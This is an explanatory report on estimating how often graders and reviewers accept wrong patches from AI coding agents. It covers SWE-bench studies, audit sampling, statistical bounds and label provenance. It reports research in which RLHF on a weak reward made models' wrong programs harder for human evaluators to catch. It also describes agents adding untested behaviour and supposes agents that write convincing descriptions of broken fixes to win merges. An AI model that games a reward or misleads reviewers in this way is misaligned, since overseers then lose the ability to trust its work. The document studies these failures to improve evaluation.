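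On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary.

Removing one of these blocks changed what the program did, for example whether it raised an exception, in 89% of the cases that Goel and colleagues could check with new inputs. The check for fewer than one person in the card-dealing version of `split_bill` is such a block. Every test on 100 cents passes without it, but the function then raises a different exception for zero people.

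Whether agents add more unneeded code than developers depends on what counts as needed:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task's test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| does that or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| does that or makes the same behavioural change as removing the developers' fix | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Agents are 2.3 points ahead of developers under the first rule and 4.5 points behind under the last. The last rule has a built-in bias towards developers because it uses their patch as the reference for behaviour. Any block in the developers' patch that affects behaviour therefore counts as needed, while a block in an agent's patch counts only if it agrees with the developers' choice.

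No person judged whether the unneeded blocks were unwanted, and Goel and colleagues didn't compare models before and after training, so the study can't show that optimisation caused the additions. It does show that a patch can contain working changes that neither running the issue's tests nor starting from the issue would lead an annotator to examine.

When Goel and colleagues asked each model to justify every change in its own patch and drop any it couldn't justify, the models dropped only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of what they dropped was needed.

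### Expert review after training on a weak reward

Reviewers rely on their experience with human-written code. They look for familiar mistakes, try a few simple inputs, and tend to trust code that handles those inputs correctly. This works reasonably well for human-written patches, because someone who misunderstood the problem usually writes code that fails on simple inputs too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well reviewers judge a model's output after training removes the easily spotted failures. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains on people's approval or on a proxy that is easier to collect. For programs, the proxy reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues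 judged actual correctness by the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs for 250 competition-style problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run tests, and didn't know whether each program came from the model before or after training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
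| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time spent per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The share of programs that the evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. The evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

Wen and colleagues counted only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and evaluators still accepted a larger share of the wrong programs after training. So training can't have caused the increase simply by removing the problems with noticeable faults, as in the example of the 30 patches. The wrong programs for these problems had become harder to judge. After training, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first. They were also more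 tangled, with fewer helper functions, and contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first.

Wen and colleagues directly checked whether the reward shared the evaluators' blind spots. The reward's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between actual correctness and the evaluators' verdicts was only 0.49. When they trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The weak reward, rather than training itself, seems to have caused most of the problem.

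Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the size of these effects. Wen and colleagues had also reported that training made models better at defending wrong answers to questions about stories. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and that the reward model was never given the story. When they corrected this and used a newer model in one of the two versions of that experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less correct.

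Chandna and colleagues offer much less evidence on the programming experiment. They found that the software cut off between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, or pieces of words. A tight limit could have encouraged dense code regardless of what the evaluators thought of it. But they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the work with human evaluators, so the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% has been neither replicated nor refuted. That result also comes from only ten students and a model that is small and old by current standards.

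The result still matters for patches because the reward was not unusual. A typical SWE-bench task has a single test for whether the patch resolves the issue. Reviewers with a reference fix, the project's code and more time than these students had would probably do better. We don't know how much better, because none of these studies had people review repository patches from the same model before and after training.

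Using a language model as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models were much worse at spotting errors in wrong programs written by frontier models than in those written by a weaker model. All the programs had passed the weak tests.

### Checkers that learned from older patches

Researchers have also tried to label patches automatically, without a reference fix. These checkers can fail badly when the patches change, even if the change is only from one generation of search-based tools to another.

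Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-scale Empirical Review of Patch Correctness Checking Approaches*, tested existing checkers on patches from a repair tool called PraPR. Most earlier tools stopped soon after finding a patch that passed the tests. PraPR tries all its possible edits, so it produces many more passing patches, most of them wrong. Wu and colleagues report that the study tested nine checkers on 1,988 patches, of which 83 were correct. Checkers that measured similarity or had learned from labelled patches did worse on the new set, and those that ran the code also rejected some correct patches with complex edits.

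*Attention* (2022), an earlier version of the study, gives examples of errors by Anti-patterns, a checker that looks for kinds of edit that are usually wrong. It accepted a wrong patch that only removed one method call, and it rejected correct patches that didn't look like a developer's work. Its rules relied on wrong patches being easy to spot and correct ones being conventional.

Only 83 of the PraPR patches (4%) were correct, so even a checker that accepted all of them and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would still accept about 190 wrong patches.

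Checkers that judge a patch by its "naturalness", meaning how predictable the code is to a language model, held up better than the others. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) reports good results from a related measure, the change in predictability that a patch causes. But both results come from search-based or template-based edits, which often look odd. Agents' patches come from language models, so even the wrong ones are likely to look natural, and these checkers may lose their advantage.

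PATCH-SIM is a useful case because its developers also tried it on human patches. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017) built it on the assumption that a correct patch should barely change how the program runs on tests that already passed, but should noticeably change how it runs on the test that failed.

| Patches | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|
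| Generated, wrong | 62 | 48 |
| Generated, correct | 0 | 29 |
| Written by developers | 16 | 178 |

Wu and colleagues report that PATCH-SIM, combined with a companion method, rejected none of the correct generated patches but 8.2% of the developers' patches. Some developers had fixed the bug by restructuring the code, which changed how even the passing tests ran.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a method that wrongly rejects 8.2% of correct patches would still keep all 29 correct patches about one time in 12. The 8.2% is probably the better estimate for agents' patches, since agents restructure code as developers do. But neither figure was measured on agents' patches, so using the method on them would require new measurements.

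### Comparison with the reference fix

People who compare a patch with the reference fix assume that the two are meant to do much the same thing, and therefore that a difference is probably a mistake. This assumption was fairly safe for early repair tools because their patches seldom contained more than one small edit.

The assumption is weaker for agents. Goel and colleagues had a model write inputs to find out what 3,559 unneeded blocks did, and ran the developers' version on the same inputs:

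| The developers' version behaves like... | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| the agent's full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| sometimes one and sometimes the other | 133 | 3.7% |
| neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| no difference found on any of the inputs | 408 | 11.5% |

In the top row, the agent added behaviour that the developers' fix doesn't have. Comparison with the reference fix is good at finding such changes, but it can't show whether they are faults. This will probably lead to more "uncertain" labels, like the 51 out of 77 in the PatchDiff study, rather than more wrong patches labelled correct.

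The row below it supports using the reference as a standard. More than a third of the blocks did what the developers' fix does, although no test required it, so agents don't write only what they need to pass the tests. Some of this agreement may come from memory, because SWE-bench fixes are public and may have been in the models' training data.

The detection rates from older studies are less likely to apply to patches optimised to pass. Random testing exposed 72% of the wrong Java patches that Ye and colleagues examined, but those patches came from tools that hadn't trained on comparable tests. If an agent's training included many tests derived from reference fixes, its remaining mistakes will tend to be in behaviour that such tests rarely exercise, as in the calculation with 200 random tests.

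### Developer acceptance

Maintainers also judge a patch by who wrote it, how well the author explains it and whether it comes with tests. For human-written patches, these are reasonable signs of care, because writing a convincing test normally requires understanding the bug.

Agents produce the same signs with less effort. In Goel and colleagues' data from SWE-bench Verified, 81.5% of the patches edited a test file. The tests were often useful. On a sample of patches with small bugs deliberately inserted, they caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 77% for the benchmark's tests.

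The tests were weakest in unneeded code, where a maintainer most needs them. They caught only 31% of the bugs there, compared with 73% in needed code. Among patches that edited tests, 52% contained only tests that the agent had written after its last necessary change to the code. The agent had seen a test fail before the fix and pass after it in only 8.7% of the patches that edited tests, although this is how a developer would normally show that a test detects the bug. New tests are therefore weaker evidence than usual that a patch has been checked.

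Merged changes by agents needed a verified follow-up fix more often than human changes in the same live projects. This fits the concern that labelling methods may work less well on patches optimised to pass, but the comparison can't separate the effect of optimisation from ordinary differences in skill. METR's 68% acceptance rate for human fixes doesn't help either, because it shows how often maintainers reject good patches rather than how often they accept bad ones.

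None of these findings concerns agents trained on merge decisions. If a company used those decisions as a reward, training would favour anything that makes a maintainer more likely to merge a patch, including a tidy description of a fix that doesn't work. Maintainers would then overlook exactly the faults that the reward fails to penalise, and the 50% in the opening example could be optimistic.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the author

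The strongest argument that labels can transfer comes from counterexamples that anyone can run. If `split_bill(101, 3)` returns shares that add up to 100, the patch is wrong whether a student, a search tool or a trained agent wrote it. The verdict depends on the issue and the output, not on how competent the author seems.

A counterexample shows that a patch is wrong, whether a person or an agent wrote it, provided the input is permitted and the requirements settle the correct result. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove a patch correct, and a search that used to expose nine wrong patches in ten may expose far fewer after training has removed the ones that are easy to catch. "Correct" labels therefore need a new estimate, for each agent, of how many faults the search misses in its patches.

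Human patches are an imperfect standard, because people who work towards a visible set of tests also stop when it passes. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Smith and colleagues gave repair tools one set of tests and kept another for evaluation. The tools' patches often failed the withheld tests, but so did patches by novice programmers. Tools given better tests produced patches that did better on the withheld ones, so optimising against a good grader can improve the patches themselves as well as how correct they look.

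A counterexample becomes less useful once it is part of the reward. Suppose somebody adds the bill of 101 cents for three people to the tests used in training. The agent's next patch might hand out at most two leftover cents. It would pass the new test and split every other bill for three people correctly, because dividing by three never leaves a remainder larger than two. But it would lose a cent when four people split 103 cents, and an annotator who still relies on the old example would wrongly label the patch correct.

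## Designing a label set to measure a grader

Anyone who wants to measure a grader's false-pass rate has to make most of the important decisions before the labelling starts. This order works:

1. Write down the standard of correctness, including how to treat behaviour that the issue leaves open.
2. Draw patches at random from the agent whose work the grader will judge, before the grader has filtered them.
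3. Run cheap automatic checks on every patch.
4. Send a random share of the patches that the grader passed, and a random share of those it failed, to careful reviewers who can't see its verdicts.
5. Keep the patches that the reviewers can't decide, and report the rate with those patches counted each way.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 whenever somebody retrains the agent, because the reviewers' miss rate may have changed as well as the grader's.

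### Writing the standard first

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much verdicts on a patch depend on the requirements it is judged against. Three of the researchers, who work at Google, judged 52 patches for five bugs. For every bug, each of them first wrote a rubric listing what a valid fix must do. When they used their own rubrics, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.31. When two of them used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person applied two different rubrics, kappa between their own two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49, so much of the disagreement came from the requirements rather than from how people read the code.

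A shared rubric makes labels more consistent, but it can also introduce the same error into all of them. The study's sample rubric, for a bug involving an uninitialised variable, requires the right starting value but also one particular C++ syntax for setting it. A patch that set the same value in the constructor would normally behave the same but still be labelled "invalid". When Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the rubrics to 504 patches that had passed their bugs' tests, it rejected 219, and 61% of those rejections cited an unmet rubric requirement, often one about style or design. A rubric for correctness labels should leave out style and design requirements or score them separately.

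A model can draft the rubric, but people have to edit it. Gemini wrote drafts for 50 bugs, and developers changed 44 of them, mostly by deleting things. They removed unnecessary constraints in 31 drafts and details copied from the reference fix in 10. The model accepted 66% of the valid patches with the unedited drafts and 93% with the edited ones.

### Drawing patches and running cheap checks

If an agent writes ten attempts per issue and the grader picks one, the sample of patches to label should come from all ten. A sample of only the chosen patches would leave out every wrong patch that the grader rejected.

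Labeling many different patches is also better than running the grader repeatedly on a few. Shen and colleagues found that what their reviewers caught varied far more with the patch under review than with the model and effort setting.

The cheap checks can include the project's full test suite, differential testing against the reference fix, and a language-model reviewer other than the grader. They give the human reviewers concrete inputs to look at. They shouldn't decide which patches stay in the sample, because a fault in a check can remove exactly the patches that matter. Shen and colleagues reran both test suites three times on each patch and replaced patches whose labels didn't reproduce. Their script missed failures that Django reports only in a summary at the end of the log, so it wrongly replaced three patches. When the three Claude models later reviewed those patches at every effort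 level, all 27 reviews accepted them. (One of the three turned out to be correct under the final labels.)

### The two-stage estimate

Suppose the grader judges 1,000 patches, passing 600 and failing 400. Reviewers then audit 100 randomly chosen patches from each group.

| | All patches | Audited | Wrong in the audit | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 600 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
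| Grader failed | 400 | 100 | 90 | 360 |

The estimated false-pass rate is 60 / (60 + 360), or about 14%. In general, if the grader passes *P* patches and rejects *R*, and the audits find a share *u* of the passes and a share *v* of the rejections to be wrong, then

*F* = *Pu* / (*Pu* + *Rv*).

Each audited pass represents six patches and each audited failure represents four, so pooling the 200 audited patches would misstate how often wrong patches pass. The pooled rate would be 10%, because ten of the 100 wrong patches in the audit had passed.

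The same weighting works when an auditor samples suspicious patches more heavily. Suppose quick checks flag 60 of the 600 passes. The auditor reviews all 60 and a sample of one in nine of the other 540, and finds 36 wrong patches among the flagged ones and two in the sample. The estimate is 36 + 2 × 9 = 54 wrong passes. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), which works out such weights for non-uniform audits, requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. An auditor who reviews only the flagged patches doesn't meet this requirement and can't estimate how many of the others are wrong.

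The estimate is sensitive to a few labels. If reviewers mistakenly label three more of the audited passes as wrong, the number of wrong passes rises from 10 to 13 and the estimate rises from 14% to 18%. If they overlook three of the ten wrong passes, the estimate falls to 10%. Three extra "wrong" labels among the audited failures would hardly change it. A second, independent review is therefore most useful on the audited passes, provided it covers all of them, not just those labeled wrong.

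If reviewers can't settle another five of the audited passes and four of the audited failures, the rate can only be given as a range, from 14% to 20%, depending on which of those nine patches are correct. *KernelAudit* (2026), an audit of programs that check AI-written code for graphics chips, handles unresolved cases this way and notes that such a range covers neither sampling error nor mistakes in the settled labels.

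### Why auditing only the passes isn't enough

An audit of the 600 patches the grader passed shows that about 60, or 10%, are wrong. This isn't enough to calculate the false-pass rate, which is the share of all wrong patches that the grader passes, because the number of wrong patches among the 400 failures is unknown.

| Share of the 400 failures that are really wrong | False-pass rate |
|---|---|
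| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 100% | 13% |

The grader in the first row rejects 360 correct patches and only 40 wrong ones. An auditor who looked only at the patches it passed couldn't tell it from the good grader in the last row.

The failures need fewer audits than the passes. For a share *r* estimated from *n* patches, the relative variance is about (1 − *r*) / (*rn*). This is 9/*n* for the passes, where one patch in ten is wrong, and about 0.11/*n* for the failures, where nine in ten are wrong. The best split is proportional to the square roots of 9 and 0.11, or nine passes for every failure. With 100 audits in each group, the 95% range for the false-pass rate is about 8% to 23%. Auditing 180 passes and 20 failures narrows it to about 9.5% to 21%.

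That split assumes the auditor already knows roughly what the audit will find. If the grader rejects many correct patches, 20 failures are too few. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* handles a similar choice by first labelling a pilot of perhaps ten items of each kind. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes benchmark audits, adds that the auditor must set the split from pilot data and not change it after seeing the final results.

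### How many wrong patches a low rate requires

Suppose a grader rejects every one of *n* patches known to be wrong. If its true false-pass rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

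| Known wrong patches, none passed | Upper bound on the false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support the claim that a grader passes fewer than 1% of wrong patches, a label set needs about 300 wrong patches, all of which the grader rejects. If the grader passes one, the set needs about 475, and if it passes two, about 630.

These numbers hold only if the patches are independent, and ten patches for the same issue often share one misunderstanding. In the worst case, 300 patches for 30 issues provide no more information than 30 patches would, and the bound is close to 10%.

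The labels' error rate also has to be lower than the error rate claimed for the grader. If three of the 300 patches labeled wrong are actually correct, a perfect grader will pass them. Three passes in 300 give an upper bound of about 2.6% on the rate at which the grader passes wrong patches, so a 1% label error rate is enough to make the claim impossible to support. The wrong patches can't be taken from the grader's own rejections, because the test would then find no passes however bad the grader was.

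Small sets can still show that a grader is poor. The 55 wrong patches that Shen and colleagues used were enough to show that reviewers who accepted at least 45% of them weren't a strong safeguard, though they were too few to support a claim that a grader accepts less than 5% of wrong patches. They could also reveal a difference between two settings, because every reviewer judged the same patches. Opus at high effort caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had caught at low effort. If effort made no difference, each of those 14 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this favourable to high effort would occur with probability 15 / 2¹⁴, or about 0.1%.

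### Natural and planted faults

A strong agent may write only one wrong patch in ten, so finding 300 wrong patches could mean labelling 3,000. It's much quicker to put faults into correct patches. For example, someone could change the developers' repair of `split_bill` so that it hands out at most two leftover cents. Nobody has to judge that patch, because splitting the bill of 103 cents among four people leaves three cents over, which shows that the patch is wrong.

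| | The agent's own wrong patches | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| How anyone knows they are wrong | Review, or a counterexample somebody finds | An input chosen to expose the fault |
| Supply | Shrinks as the agent improves | As many as the team wants |
| If the grader passes none of 300 | It probably passes under 1% of this agent's wrong patches | It catches this kind of planted fault |
| If it passes many | Its false-pass rate is high | It has a blind spot of unknown practical importance |

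Planted faults can't measure a grader's false-pass rate in use, because whoever plants them chooses how hard they are to detect. They can be too easy, since a single altered line in otherwise good code may stand out, whereas an agent that misread the issue will write code that is consistent with its mistake. They can also be too hard. Shen and colleagues cite a study by Trad and colleagues in which a model judging security patches built to deceive it was right only 55.4% of the time on average. That result is a warning for anyone whose grader faces an adversary, but it is little evidence of how well a grader catches honest mistakes.

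Every planted fault needs an input that the program is meant to handle and that makes the altered patch fail. Without such an input, the altered patch may behave exactly like the original. Patches checked this way can also go into the reviewers' queue to test how accurate the reviewers are.

### Keeping old failures after retraining

As an agent improves, it can stop producing the mistakes needed to test its grader. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) examines this outside programming, in tasks where success requires meeting two conditions. In one task, a model must solve school mathematics problems and put each answer in a box. A checker for the box should be easy to evaluate.

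They measured checkers by AUC, the chance that a checker scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting half. A perfect checker of the box gets every comparison right when the failed answer has no box. When the failed answer has a box and is wrong for another reason, the checker gives both the same score. If *q* is the share of failures that do have a box, its AUC is

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × ½ = 1 − *q*/2.

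Before training, *q* was 0.16 and the perfect checker's AUC was 0.92. After training, the model nearly always drew the box, *q* was 0.96, and the unchanged checker's AUC was 0.52, barely above chance.

The same could happen to a grader that only checks whether a patch resolves the issue. Once the agent resolves nearly every issue, most of its wrong patches will be wrong because they break something else, and the grader will look useless when measured against a label for overall correctness. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend measuring each component against its own kind of failure and keeping those failures in the data. For patches, this means recording separately whether a patch resolves the issue and whether it breaks anything, and keeping the wrong patches from earlier versions of the agent. Results on the old patches should stay separate from the new two-stage estimate, which requires fresh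 patches.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few careful ones

The quick checks from step 3 can also make the audit more precise. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It averages the quick labels over all patches, then subtracts their average error, measured against the careful labels.

Suppose a cheap reviewer judges 15% of the 600 passed patches to be wrong. In the audited sample of 100, it judges 18 to be wrong, while the careful reviewers judge 12 to be wrong, so it overstates the share by six points. The corrected estimate is 15 − 6 = 9%. The audit alone would have given 12%, but the cheap reviewer flagged 18% of the audited patches compared with 15% overall, which shows that the sample happened to include more suspicious patches than average.

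*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, in which a factor λ sets how much weight the cheap labels get:

estimate = λ × (average cheap label on the unaudited patches) + average of (careful label − λ × cheap label) on the audited ones.

For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased relative to the careful labels, even if the cheap labels are biased. Mistakes in the careful labels carry over into the estimate.

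The benefit of adding cheap labels depends on their correlation *ρ* with the careful ones. With the best λ and plenty of cheap labels, the variance falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its value with careful labels alone. For example, Shi and colleagues guided a model judge with edited rubrics. Their published rates imply that it accepted 41 of 44 valid patches and 22 of 71 invalid ones, a false-pass rate of 31%, so its verdicts couldn't replace careful labels. But its correlation with the human consensus was about 0.61, so adding its verdicts would make 100 careful labels as informative as about 158. That is a useful gain, though it required two people to review each bug's rubric.

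Researchers disagree about whether to use prediction-powered inference or the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the careful labels come from a different population than the one being evaluated, whereas Rogan–Gladen stays valid as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both populations. Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice here because a random audit of the agent's own patches ensures that the careful labels come from the right population, while the judge's error rates could change between populations.

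The guarantee disappears if the auditor picks the next patch after looking at earlier results. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume a sampling plan fixed beforehand, though newer versions allow choices based on earlier results.

### What the labels cost

Model reviews are cheap. At list prices, the reviews by Shen and colleagues cost from 0.2 cents (Haiku at low effort) to 12 cents (Opus at high effort) each, so reviewing 1,000 patches once would cost roughly $2 to $120. Median review times ranged from 17 seconds to a minute. These figures exclude the cost of rented machines, which the researchers didn't record separately.

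Human time is the main expense, and reported times for expert review vary enormously. The table applies these times to the audit of 200 patches, with three reviewers per patch.

| Time per judgment | Where the figure comes from | Total for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes 13 seconds | Upper limit in the study with 35 Java developers | 22 hours |
| 16 minutes | Estimate for patches to security bugs | 160 hours |
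| 1 hour | Annotators who checked SWE-Judge | 600 hours |

At 16 minutes per judgment, labelling 3,000 patches to find 300 wrong ones would take one person 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Few teams will spend that long, so few claims of false-pass rates below 1% on natural patches are likely to rest on adequate labels.

A rubric could reduce the time per patch when many patches address the same bug. Shi and colleagues haven't measured the saving but plan a user study to do so. Their set had only two or three patches per bug, and a set with one patch per issue would need a new rubric for every patch.

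### Recording the evidence behind each label

Other people can use a label set only if they know how its labels were assigned. In their November 2026 audit of 33 studies, Wu and colleagues propose a profile that records five kinds of evidence for every verdict on a patch. The right-hand column applies this profile to the first patch to `split_bill`, which loses a cent.

| Evidence | What to record | Example |
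|---|---|---|
| Test provenance | Who wrote each test, and what the agent saw of it or its results | The developers wrote the hidden test, and the agent saw neither the test nor its result |
| Behavioural scope | Which behaviours and inputs the checks covered | Bills of 90 and 100 cents for three people, then 101 |
| Source of expected outcomes | Where the right answer comes from | The issue, which says that the shares must add up to the total |
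| Execution integrity | Software versions, skipped tests, errors, timeouts, repeated runs | All tests ran, with no skips or errors |
| Adjudication | Who decided, by what rule, and who disagreed | A reviewer ran 101 cents, got shares totalling 100, and labelled the patch wrong |

The first row is stricter than it looks. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible if the agent keeps trying until the test passes, even if the agent never sees it, because the test's results shaped the patch. They also treat the source of a test's expected outcomes as separate from the source of the test itself. A test can be hidden from the agent and still be based on the same misreading of the issue, for instance if the same model wrote both the test and the patch.

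They don't combine the five entries into a score, since strong evidence of one kind doesn't make up for weak evidence of another. They also ask evaluators to publish how many patches remain after each filter and the cost of each stage of checking.

Nobody has tested whether two people would fill in the profile the same way. Wu and colleagues checked one another's entries but did not use separate blind raters, so they report no agreement figures. They acknowledge that the profile's reliability and its effect on reviewers' workload still need testing. Several entries require the kind of judgment on which the Google raters disagreed until they shared a rubric, so for now the profile is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.
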